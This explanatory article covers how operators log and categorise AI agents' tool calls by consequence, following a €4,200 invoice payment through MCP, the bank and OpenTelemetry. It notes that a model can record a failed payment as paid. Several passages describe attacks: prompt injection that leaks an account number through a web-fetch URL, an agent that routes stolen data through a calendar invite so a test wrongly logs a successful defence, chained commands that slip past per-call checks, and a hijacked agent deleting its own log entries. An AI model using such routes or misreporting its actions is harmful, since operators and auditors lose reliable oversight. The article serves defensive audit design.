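# Logging and reporting what AI agents do, by the consequences of their actions

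## Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. It might search a mailbox, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. Logging and reporting these actions by consequence means recording each one, sorting the records by what the action did to the world, and counting the records in each category for a manager, auditor or regulator to read. Banks and airlines have long kept comparable records. Agents make record-keeping harder because one task can pass through several organisations' systems, and each organisation holds a different part of the record.

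### Agents and tool calls

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, messaging other agents or calling an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world, towards long-range goals, with little human intervention. On this view, a language model by itself is not an agent. Anthropic's definition includes some simple systems, such as a chatbot that looks up the weather, but it still suits record-keeping better because tool calls can be counted, unlike degrees of agency.

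*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify its surroundings. A *tool call* is one request by an agent to a program that reads or changes something outside the model. The model only produces text, part of which may name a tool and supply its inputs. The software around the model then runs or refuses the call and returns the result to the model.

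Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling them. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and it may run on the user's machine or a remote one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, defines the form of a call. The agent's software sends a tool's name and a set of arguments, and the server returns a result with a flag for errors. In the specification's example, the software calls a tool named `get_weather` with the argument "New York" and receives a temperature, and a call that pays an invoice has the same form.

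### One invoice, followed to the bank

Suppose an accounts clerk types "pay the March invoice from our packaging supplier" into an agent, and the invoice is for €4,200. The clerk's company is the *operator*, the organisation that deploys the agent and decides which tools it may use. The model runs on the computers of a *model provider*, a separate company that receives the operator's requests. The agent makes eight tool calls. It searches the mailbox, opens the invoice, looks up the supplier, fetches the purchase order and checks the delivery note. Then it creates the payment, marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger and emails the supplier a confirmation. The clerk may see only a closing message that the invoice is paid.

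**The operator** can record the most. Its software holds the clerk's instruction, every request to the model and every reply, and all eight calls and their results. It can also record who approved what. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The operator can also link the eight calls into a *session*, which is a record of all the calls an agent makes for one task.

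The operator does not have the bank's record of the payment. A result with no error flag shows only that the payment tool reported no error. The bank may have accepted the instruction and then rejected it an hour later because the supplier had closed the account. Unless the operator's software checks the payment's status again or someone compares the log with the bank statement, the log will continue to show the payment as successful even though it never arrived.

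**The model provider** sees much of the content, because the operator's software usually sends the conversation so far with each new request. The provider therefore receives the clerk's instruction, the text of the invoice and the details of the payment call, but it cannot tell from these whether the payment happened. Its evidence is a line of text in the next request reporting that the bank accepted the instruction, and a test system connected to a dummy bank would produce the same line. When Anthropic examined calls by its customers' agents, it could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had gone through, and it believed that many apparent thefts of data were really security evaluations.

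Anthropic also could not see human review that happened after a tool call. If the operator's finance director has to release every payment above €1,000, the provider's record of the €4,200 payment may make it look as if the agent acted alone. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of a customer's requests belonged to the same task, so it analysed each call in isolation. It could follow a task from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it makes both the model and the surrounding software.

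**The tool server** receives far less. For the payment, it gets a tool name, a payee's account number, an amount and a reference. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, the operator's software, and a server should not be able to see into other servers. This protects privacy but makes investigation harder. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice, the evidence is in the mailbox, while the payment server receives a normal-looking request to pay a valid account.

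A server may not be able to tell that two calls belong together. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, which were continuing connections between an agent's software and a server, so that large services could spread requests over many machines. Each request is now separate, and linking calls is left to whoever builds the software. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents one way to do this, in which the operator's software attaches a shared trace identifier to each request and every server copies that identifier into its own records.

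**The bank** has the best evidence that money moved. It can record the account, payee, amount, time, credentials used for the instruction and final settlement, but it may not know that an agent was involved. Accounting software has sent payment instructions to banks for decades, and an instruction from the payment server can look just like one of those. If the agent works through a web browser instead, it looks to the bank as if the clerk is logging in from the clerk's own computer. The trade magazine Digital Transactions quotes a source who works with banks as saying that banks cannot reliably distinguish a customer from an agent acting for that customer. This is only one person's remark, but it fits how banks built their controls.

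Those controls assume a human user. UK and EU rules on "strong customer authentication" require two independent proofs of identity when a user starts an electronic payment, usually a PIN, a fingerprint or a tap on a phone. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that an agent cannot supply these in the conventional way. Even when the clerk taps the phone, the bank learns only that a person approved the payment, not that software chose the payee and filled in the amount.

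*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), divides an agent's payment into three layers: forming the intent, authorising the payment and settling it. For the invoice, the operator has the record of the intent and the bank has the record of the settlement. Authorisation falls between them, and the note lists the difficulty of tracing it among the main risks of letting agents pay.

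In some cases, a bank can see signs that an agent sent a request. Stein names Griffin Bank as one business that publishes its own MCP tools. A bank that runs the tool server itself receives the MCP request directly, and clients should identify themselves in each request. This strongly suggests that an agent sent it, although the identification names an application and comes from that application's maker.

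### The proposal to make agents visible

The general idea of recording what agents do so that outsiders can govern them goes back to Chan and colleagues, who presented their paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2024. They cited existing rules on flight recorders and stockbrokers' records, and their contribution was to ask what the equivalent information about agents would be and who could collect it. By "visibility" they meant information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they assessed three ways to get it.

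An *agent identifier* is a label on what an agent sends out, such as an extra line in a request to a bank. It may show only that an agent was involved, or it may identify the particular agent and the people responsible for it. *Real-time monitoring* checks actions as they happen and may stop them, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud, but it does not require keeping the data. *Activity logs* preserve the data so that investigators can later work out what an agent did and why.

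Chan and colleagues expected that the party running an agent could use its logs to study how a tool affects the agent's behaviour as a whole, and that the tool's provider could use its own logs to study the tool's effects. If an invoice were disputed, an auditor would want the operator's log to find out where the wrong account number came from and the bank's log to find out whether the money left the account.

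The paper is slightly dated in using one word, "deployer", for both companies that run agents and companies that serve the underlying model, and in reasoning that the deployer can see an agent's inputs and outputs by default. In the invoice example, these are two different companies. The operator has the whole session, while the model provider, according to Anthropic's evidence, has requests that it cannot reliably link together.

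Activity that can be logged may also go unlogged. Cloud providers were already offering some business customers terms under which nobody logged their requests. Chan and colleagues took the privacy concern behind such terms seriously, because if agents act for people in most parts of life, a full record of the agents is close to a full record of the people. They proposed that logs be more detailed for riskier activities, but did not call for immediate adoption. They also noted that someone could avoid the scheme by running a downloaded model on private hardware, with no deployer to keep a log, and that an agent could skip the official interface and operate a website as a person would.

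Payment companies have since adopted a specialised form of the identifier. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a draft standard that includes a signed "payment mandate", which shows the card network and the card's issuer that an agent was involved and whether a person was present. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a version in which a user who will be absent signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs the particular purchase with its own key. The payment processor must return a signed receipt of acceptance or rejection, which would fill part of the gap in the operator's log. But AP2 is designed for a shopper using a merchant's checkout. A supplier's invoice for goods already delivered has no checkout for the mandate to refer to, so the bank would have roughly the same information about the clerk's €4,200 payment as it had without AP2.

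### Logs, telemetry and the trouble with totals

The same eight calls can produce two kinds of record. An *audit log* records individual actions so that someone can later establish who did what and with what result. It would hold a separate entry for the €4,200 payment, with enough detail to find that payment again. *Telemetry* consists of measurements that running systems send automatically, usually for someone to count or average. The same payment would add one to the day's count of payment calls and might slightly change the average response time.

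Keeping only a sample of calls to save storage can work for telemetry but not for an audit log. Suppose an operator keeps every tenth call, chosen at random. Multiplying the kept payments by ten still gives a fair estimate of the month's payments, provided there were plenty of them, but there is only a 10% chance that the log contains the one payment now in dispute. Telemetry does protect privacy better, because an operator can give a regulator a table of totals without handing over anyone's invoices. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have begun to retire its logging feature and now point developers to general-purpose tools instead, so an operator that wants an audit log has to build one.

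Readers can learn very little about what agents did from a raw total of calls. The clerk's invoice took eight calls, one of which moved money. If the scan is poor and the agent opens the file twelve more times, the session has twenty calls but still only one payment, of €4,200. Another agent, working from a list that someone has already checked, might make twenty calls that are all payments. Both sessions add twenty to the total. Totals are still attractive because they are easy and fairly harmless to share, and in 2026 both Anthropic and Stein published large ones. Anthropic counted real calls, while Stein counted published tools and their downloads.

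Repetitive work systematically distorts counts of tool calls because it produces so many of them. Anthropic cautions that its sample of individual calls gives extra weight to jobs with long runs of calls, such as software projects in which an agent repeatedly edits the same files. If such work doubles while payments stay level, the total number of calls rises steeply and the share that are payments falls, even though agents are paying out as much money as before. An operator has to count payments separately from reads to see that payments haven't changed.

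Sorting calls by tool name is an easy first step, but the name doesn't always show what a call does. Since July 2026, MCP has required requests sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway, a program that passes requests along, can count calls by name without opening them. For `get_weather`, the name is enough to tell what the call does. The specification also gives the example of `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database command the agent writes. A command that looks up a supplier's address and one that deletes every supplier on file would reach the gateway under the same name.

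## Choosing categories of consequence

Sorting by consequence puts the command that deletes every supplier and the address lookup in different categories, even though the agent sent both through `execute_sql`. The operator first has to decide which differences between consequences are worth recording.

No standard list of categories exists. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to classify agents' tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) lists seven approaches they identified, which classify a tool by its function, what it can access, the harm it could do, its reliability, the form of its inputs, how easily someone can observe its effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using it. The participants did not settle on one approach, and some suggested combining several. A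 developer can usually describe a tool's function once for every customer, but its risk depends more on where the operator uses it. For example, deleting files is harmless in a folder of test data but can be ruinous in a customer archive.

### Five dimensions of consequence

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) derives three dimensions from a collection of 538 tools on 36 MCP servers. *Type of action* is what the tool does, such as reading, creating, modifying, deleting, sending, spending or running code. *Data sensitivity* is whether the tool handles health, financial, location or identity data, or personal communications. *Externality* is whether the action affects only the user's environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

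Reversibility and size need their own entries. An operator may be able to restore one deleted file from a backup but not another, although both calls are deletions. Two payments can match in type, data and external effect while one is a thousand times larger. Four of the calls from the clerk's invoice differ on these five dimensions as follows.

| Call | Type | Can the operator undo it unaided? | External effect | Data | Size |
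|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Read | Nothing to undo | None | Private correspondence | Messages returned |
| Mark the invoice as paid | Modify | Yes | None | Financial | One ledger entry |
| Email the supplier | Send | No | The supplier receives it | Business correspondence | One recipient |
| Pay the invoice | Spend | No | Money leaves the company | Financial | €4,200 |

The mailbox search changes nothing, yet it may expose more private material than the payment does.

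All of this describes what a call did, but before deployment, security teams also ask what an agent *could* do. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, includes questions about which actions an agent can take, on whose behalf, and how large its "blast radius" is, meaning how far damage could spread. An agent authorized to pay invoices has a large blast radius even in a month when it pays none. An operator therefore needs a list of permissions as well as a log, and can use the same categories for both.

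### Why "read" and "write" are not enough

Many safeguards sort calls only into reads and writes. Yan gives the example of opening a bank record, which changes nothing but involves private information. If an agent mistakenly opens the bank records of 5,000 customers, a log with only those two categories will show 5,000 reads, with no sign that the information was private.

Some reads also send information out. To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can contain almost any text. An attacker could plant an instruction in a document telling the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site and put a customer's account number at the end of the address. The attacker could then find the account number in the site's ordinary visitor log.

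AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks that researchers use to test whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) read the descriptions of its 69 tools and sorted them by hand into 44 local reads, one external read (the tool that fetches web pages) and 24 writes or outward actions.

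The aim was to find calls that a security check could skip. The reasoning was that a hijacked agent does no harm until it writes or sends something. When Shavit replayed an older model's logged runs, skipping checks on the local reads let no more attacks through at the harmful step, but also skipping checks on the web fetch weakened security. The local reads include reads of the user's own bank data. A check against hijacking can skip these because it still examines any later attempt to send the data away, but an auditor looking for privacy breaches would need to separate them from the other local reads.

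A web fetch is more worrying once the agent has data it could leak. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a rule based on this idea, also by replaying recorded runs. Once the agent had read some data, the rule required approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, a simple read/write rule would have stopped 18 of these actions and the new rule all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simple rule.

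All 11 extra catches depended on treating web fetches as possible leaks. The runs used a single model, and 18 other successful attacks had to be left out, so these results are no reason to expect a perfect score elsewhere. Still, nine extra interruptions are a very small burden for 11 more catches.

### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility has degrees. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that can change course mid-task, sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. Cancelling a hotel booking for a fee is compensation, because the traveller no longer has the room but has lost some money. The idea of compensation comes from 1980s database research on "sagas", which split a long transaction into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it.

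Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, adding one for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work. They say exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or whoever it acts for already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. An audit log can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the other two. If an agent changes a price from €40 to €4, the log preserves the old price, but it neither gives the agent permission to restore that price nor cancels the orders customers have already placed.

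In experiments, Waghmare and Sufi found that undoing a mistake could destroy other people's work. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph after the agent's change, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time, while merging the versions kept it. They also found that the same action could be reversible in one browser but not in another. When they closed and reopened a tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. An operator therefore can't label "close tab" as reversible in every case.

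Undoing an action often requires preparation before it runs. For example, nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the delete command alone. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, every tool has three parts: one saves whatever an undo would need, one carries out the action, and one reverses it. *CoAgent* treats sending external mail and executing a payment as impossible to reverse.

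Suppliers sometimes refund payments. Waghmare and Sufi allow for such compensation, but warn that the existence of a refund function does not prove that it would put everything right. It is simpler for an operator to call an action irreversible when the operator cannot undo its effect without someone else's help. By that rule, a payment and a sent email are both irreversible, because the operator needs the supplier to agree to a refund or the recipient to agree to delete the email.

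Reversibility cannot replace size or data sensitivity in the record, because it doesn't measure how serious an action is. Sending a thank-you note with a spelling mistake is irreversible but trivial. An operator may be able to reverse a price cut across a whole shop in a minute and still lose thousands of euros before anyone notices it.

### Schemes for different jobs

NIST's workshop report includes a scheme that divides tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. Perception tools include internet search and physical sensors. Reasoning tools include calculators and memory. Action tools include those for logging in, running code, making phone calls and directing other agents. Stein applied the same three groups to published MCP tools to track changes across the whole market. The scheme suits that job because an outsider can apply it to a tool's public description. It is too coarse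 for an operator, since editing a draft, emailing a customer and deleting a database all count as action.

Stein also separated narrow tools, such as one that only transfers cryptocurrency, from *general-purpose tools*, such as a browser or a command line, which can produce many different consequences. To rate a tool's stakes, Stein used O\*NET, a US database that scores the impact of each occupation's decisions from 0 to 100. Scores below 50 count as low stakes and scores above 75 as high. But the score belongs to the occupation that the tool supports, so a trading tool gets the same rating whether the agent places an order for €10 or €10 million.

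Financial firms need finer distinctions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes that a bank could use to tell its supervisors what each agent may and may not do. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Not applicable |
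| Analyse or compute | Reconcile figures in memory | Not applicable |
| Draft for a person | Draft an email | Fully reversible |
| Recommend or route | Recommend escalating a case | Fully reversible |
| Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| Transact within limits | Block a card | Partially reversible |
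| Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| Delegate | Create another agent | Amplifying |

The last two classes rank above moving money because they increase what an agent can do next. An administrator may withdraw a permission in seconds, but that does not undo what the agent has already done with it. The two classes at the top of the table have no reversibility grade. Hsu and colleagues explicitly leave out the risk that reads leak data through security flaws. They cover sensitive data with a separate "data authority" label, which can substantially raise the risk of an agent that only reads.

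*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) divides actions more finely, into 33 classes. Its system, OATS, checks each command that an agent tries to run on a user's machine. It splits file writes by whether the file holds documentation, tests, routine code, business logic or a list of outside software, because mistakes in these have different consequences. Each class has a severity rank. An agent that builds up a record of approved calls can run calls in 20 of the classes without review. The other 13, which rank 75 or higher, always need review. They include reading credentials, deleting a code repository and running a program straight from the internet.

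### Few categories or many

A few categories can be enough when each one triggers a definite rule. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses four: calls that only compute, calls that read, writes that someone can correct later, and destructive calls. Before a write, the agent must read whatever it is about to change, and it must get the user's confirmation before a destructive call. Splitting writes into more kinds would not improve these rules.

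A small number of categories is also easier for people to use, but they may still not use them well. Yan asked participants without a software background to set rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They probably did so because three of the categories included both actions the user wanted and actions the user had not requested, so a rule such as "never spend money" would have blocked both. Five of the 18 actions in the simulated day fitted none of the four categories and ran automatically.

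The problem with having many categories is that some contain hardly any calls. Taneja and Weber calculate how many approved calls in a row an operator should want before letting an agent work unreviewed. An operator who will tolerate errors in 2% of calls should want 149, to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. OATS keeps this count separately for each class and each resource, such as a particular repository. An agent that makes two calls a month in a class would need more than six years to reach 149.

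More categories also create more boundaries to disagree about. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with an AI system's help and agreed with the draft label for only 75, even though there were just five classes. Some of the differences arose because the definitions left questions open, such as whether it matters that an outsider might notice a change. Software that assigns the categories will add its own mistakes.

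Operators can avoid much of the trade-off by nesting categories. The log can use narrow classes such as "delete a test file" and "delete a customer record", each belonging to exactly one broad class, while reports to managers show only the broad totals. Operators can combine narrow classes later by adding their counts, but splitting a broad class requires going back to the individual entries, which they may no longer have.

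### Classes or a numerical score

Some designers use a number in place of a class, or alongside it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe software that decides before each call whether to run it, check it further, try it in a safe copy or ask a person. They point out that two calls may each have a 20% chance of being wrong when one is a search that the agent can cheaply repeat and the other is a transfer that nobody can reverse. So they multiply two numbers:

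risk = probability of error × consequence if wrong

The consequence is on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is also a product:

consequence = severity of the tool × scope of the call, with any result above 1 reduced to 1

Severity is a fixed number for each tool, based on whether the tool can write, use special privileges, handle sensitive data or transfer value. Scope is set for each call, based on the number of records, the amount of money or the difficulty of reversing the call.

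Suppose a payment tool has a severity of 0.4, and its designer sets scope at 0.5 for a $1,000 payment and at 3 for a $120,000 payment. Multiplying severity by scope gives consequences of 0.2 and 1.2, and the limit reduces 1.2 to 1. If each payment has a 2% chance of being wrong, the risks are 0.004 and 0.02. The larger payment is 120 times the size but has only five times the risk, and this ratio comes entirely from the limit and the designer's numbers.

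A score can rank calls within a class, but it can also hide differences. A read with a 50% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.02 has a risk of 0.01, and so does a transfer with a 1% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 1. Zhang and colleagues keep reversibility out of the score and use it to decide which safeguards are possible. For example, the software can try a reversible edit in a safe copy, but not a real payment.

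In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 7.02% of tasks included a seriously harmful error when the software chose safeguards based on how reversible each action was. The figure was 15.53% when the software could only run extra checks, using the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard works, so these figures are not predictions of what would happen in a real company.

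For an audit log, classes are better than scores. An auditor can check whether a call was a payment, but not whether its consequence score should be 0.6. If the log keeps the class, amount and data label separately, anyone can calculate a score from them later and recalculate it when the weights change. A score is more useful for a survey of many unrelated customers whose tools share no list of classes. Anthropic used a score from 1 to 10 in its study of agents' autonomy and risk.

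### Calls that fit two categories

An action that fits several categories is usually assigned to the most serious one. Waghmare and Sufi, Taneja and Weber, and Yan all use some version of this rule. It works only if the operator has written down the order of seriousness beforehand. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gives one such order for grading attacks on agents, from most to least serious: actions that expand someone's access, actions that reach another person or shared data, irreversible actions that affect only the user, and reversible actions.

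One of Owiredu-Ashley's test runs shows why the rule has to depend on the details of a call. The test removed the agent's email tool to stop the agent from sending information to an attacker. The agent then added the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the information there. AgentDojo checked for an email and recorded a successful defence. Creating an event is normally a reversible write, but inviting an outsider also sends a message, so the call belongs with messages.

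Counting each call once, in its most serious category, makes the category counts add up to the total but slightly undercounts the less serious categories. For example, if messages rank above deletions, a call that emails a file to a customer and then deletes the original is counted only as a message. The log should keep every label that applies, so that someone can still find all the deletions.

Operators also need a rule for calls that fit no category. Waghmare and Sufi treat them as irreversible, which is the safest choice for software that decides whether a call may run. OATS puts an unrecognised command in a general class for ordinary commands, where an agent can eventually earn the right to act without review. In one of Taneja and Weber's trials, 145 of the 170 decisions fell into that class. Labelling all 145 irreversible would have made a report alarming and nearly useless, but counting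 unfamiliar commands as routine could hide a dangerous one. Listing unknown calls on a separate line is a more honest way to report them.

No rule for single calls can deal with consequences that arise from several calls together. An agent can download a program, make it executable and run it with three separate commands, none of which alone amounts to running a program from the internet. OATS missed this in all three of its test cases. Hsu and colleagues give an example in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Owiredu-Ashley reserves the top level of the scale for chains of harmful actions that escalate. An operator can similarly give the whole session a category as well as each call.

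### One company's month

An invented company has agents that make 1,000,000 tool calls in a month. It uses five broad categories, from most to least serious: payment, permanent deletion, message, reversible write and read. It places each call in the most serious category that fits. A deletion counts as permanent only if the company has no copy it can restore by itself. The company does not let its agents change access rights, so it has no category for that.

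| Category | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 900,000 | 90% |
| Reversible writes | 92,000 | 9.2% |
| Messages sent | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Permanent deletions | 1,900 | 0.19% |
| Payments | 100 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The messages, permanent deletions and payments count as irreversible, and together they make up 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the total. That figure includes 6,000 messages that may be mostly routine confirmations, and it leaves out every read of private data. If 1% of the company's reads opened bank or health records, that would be 9,000 calls, more than all the irreversible ones. The company therefore labels sensitive data separately from the five categories.

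It also records amounts. The 100 payments total $250,000, an average of $2,500, but one payment is $120,000, or 48% of the total. The other 99 average about $1,313.

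## Recording each action

The invented company could add up its payments only because each payment's log entry contained an amount. An operator often can't recover a detail that it didn't record when a call ran, so it has to anticipate what people will ask.

### A full record of the payment

Below is one possible record of the clerk's €4,200 payment, with invented details. The company requires its finance director to approve any payment above €1,000.

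| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 31 March 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Did the agent pay before or after the supplier changed its bank details? |
| Session | Session 20417, call 6 | Which calls led up to this one? |
| Acting for | Accounts clerk, user 381 | Who asked for the payment? |
| Agent and model | Invoice agent 2.3 and the exact model version | Did errors begin after an update? |
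| Tool | `create_payment`, version 1.8 | Which software handled the payment? |
| Arguments | €4,200.00 to the account ending 7731, reference INV-0318, plus a fingerprint of the complete arguments | How much did the agent send, and to whom? |
| Consequence category | Payment, external effect, financial data (category list 3) | Which line of the monthly report includes this call? |
| Permission decision | Allowed by rule PAY-2, subject to approval | Did the company's rules let the agent do this? |
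| Approval | Finance director, user 12, at 09:13:40, with the same fingerprint | Did a person agree to this exact payment? |
| Result | Accepted at 09:14:09, no error | What did the payment tool report? |
| Outside reference | Bank payment 88-402915 | Which line of the bank statement is this? |

The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. The hash ties the director's approval to one payment. Without it, the director might approve €4,200 to the supplier's real account, and the agent might then send the money to an account number it found in a fraudulent email. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for preserving evidence about agents, lists this kind of mismatch between the approved and executed action among the ways an audit trail can fail.

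The software should write the fields from the time through the approval before it sends the call. It can then add the result and the bank's reference in a second entry linked to the first. An entry written only after the call can show that a payment happened, but not that anything checked it first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes two linked entries for high-risk systems whenever an agent moves money or changes something outside itself. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops many internet standards, which has not adopted it.

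The category has a version number because operators change their definitions. If the company moves calendar invitations from "reversible write" to "message" in June, its May and June totals are no longer comparable, and the version number shows that the definitions changed. The agent's settings can also change while its model stays the same. Sharif therefore recommends starting each session with an entry containing a hash of the settings and a list of the available tools, which also shows what the agent could have done.

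The bank's reference is easy to forget. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends recording the user, model version, inputs, outputs, tool calls and whether each action succeeded, but doesn't mention references issued by outside systems. Sharif's format has no field for them either. Without the bank's reference, an auditor has to match the log to the bank statement by amount and date, and if the company pays the same supplier €4,200 twice in a week, the auditor may have to guess which payment is which.

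### Where to make the record

A recorder inside the agent's own program has the most context. It can save the clerk's instruction, the steps the agent planned and any work that never leaves the machine. But it records only what the agent asked for. If the agent runs a script that deletes 500 files, this recorder may log only the command that started the script.

The operator's software around the agent can record who has logged in and who approved what, but it can miss actions that bypass it. For example, an agent with a command line can contact a website directly, and the software may record only that the agent ran a command.

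A gateway in front of the tools can record calls from many agents, including calls it refuses. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, warns that a gateway misses planning, local tools and any call that bypasses it. The warning is credible because it appears on the blog of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway. A gateway also can record the clerk's identity only if the operator's software passes it on.

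The tool can record an action's effect most directly. For example, a database can record that a command deleted 412 rows, while the gateway has only the text of the command. However, the tool doesn't receive the conversation or the calls that the gateway refused.

For a payment, at least the gateway's entry and the tool's entry are worth keeping. The operator can match them by their shared trace identifier, which Model Context Protocol documentation places inside the call itself. If only the gateway has an entry, the call probably got lost on the way to the tool. If only the tool has one, something probably reached it without going through the gateway.

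### Keeping the agent away from its own log

If a coding agent has a command line and its log is a file on the same machine, an attacker who hijacks the agent with a planted instruction can tell it to delete the last ten lines of the log when it finishes. The agent could also destroy evidence without an attacker, for example by clearing old logs when asked to free up disk space. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers could erase the evidence that they took over an agent, and reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

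The agent shouldn't write its own log entries, even if nobody is attacking it. A language model can record an invoice as paid when the payment tool returned an error. The recorder should copy the request and response from the software that handled them and ignore the model's summary.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, puts the permission check and the log on a separate machine. The agent's machine doesn't hold the rules or the keys. Sharif does let an agent write its own records if no outside authority has verified its identity, but recommends that the session's first entry declare this.

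In other cases Sharif recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway, arguing that it has no incentive to leave anything out. But the gateway usually belongs to the operator, who may have a strong incentive to hide an expensive mistake and could still tamper with the log even if the agent can't.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Many operators already collect telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for it. OpenTelemetry represents each operation as a *span*, a record with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. The span must always include the operation's name, which should be `execute_tool`, and must also include the type of error if the call fails. OpenTelemetry recommends adding the tool's name, description and type, and an identifier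 for the call.

Arguments and results are optional, and OpenTelemetry recommends leaving them out unless the user asks for them, because they may be large or sensitive. With the default settings, the span for the clerk's payment would show that `create_payment` ran for two seconds without an error, but not the amount, €4,200, or the payee.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of attributes for generative AI, includes the conversation, the agent's version and the model's name, but it has no attribute for an action's consequences. The closest is the tool's type, which can be "function" (runs on the client's side), "extension" (runs on the agent's side and calls outside services) or "datastore" (looks up data). A weather lookup and a bank transfer could both be functions, even though their consequences differ.

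The list has no attribute for permission or approval either. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes this to the spec's intended reader, a developer looking for bugs. An auditor needs to know who authorised the agent and whether a person approved the particular call. I would add the outside reference number, which a developer rarely needs.

These definitions may change. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of August, it still labelled them "Development" and had not made an official release from the new repository. Operators can add custom attributes, so a company could attach `company.consequence = payment` to every relevant span. That works within one company, but an auditor comparing two companies would have to check that both use "payment" to mean the same thing.

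### Refused, failed and repeated calls

The log should give a refused call the category it would have had if it had gone ahead, and mark it as refused, so that reports can count attempted payments separately from completed ones. A refused payment moves no money, but ten refused payments to the same unfamiliar account may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent. Sharif's format has five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. It can also include a reason for a denial, such as a missing permission.

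In Sharif's two-entry method, the entries written before and after a payment can both have the outcome "success". In the first, this means only that the software authorised the payment; in the second, it means that the payment tool reported no error. A program that counts every payment entry marked "success" would count the €4,200 payment twice, and would also count an authorised payment that later failed. It should count only the "success" entries written after execution.

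Timeouts are harder to deal with because the payment may have gone through. Suppose the bank accepts the payment but its reply gets lost. The operator's software records a timeout, the agent tries again, and the supplier is paid twice, receiving €8,400 in total. If the first attempt were logged as a failure, the log would show only one payment. The operator can reduce the risk of paying twice by sending the same payment identifier with both attempts, so that the payment server can recognise the repeat if it supports such identifiers. A report should list a timed-out payment as unresolved until someone checks with the bank.

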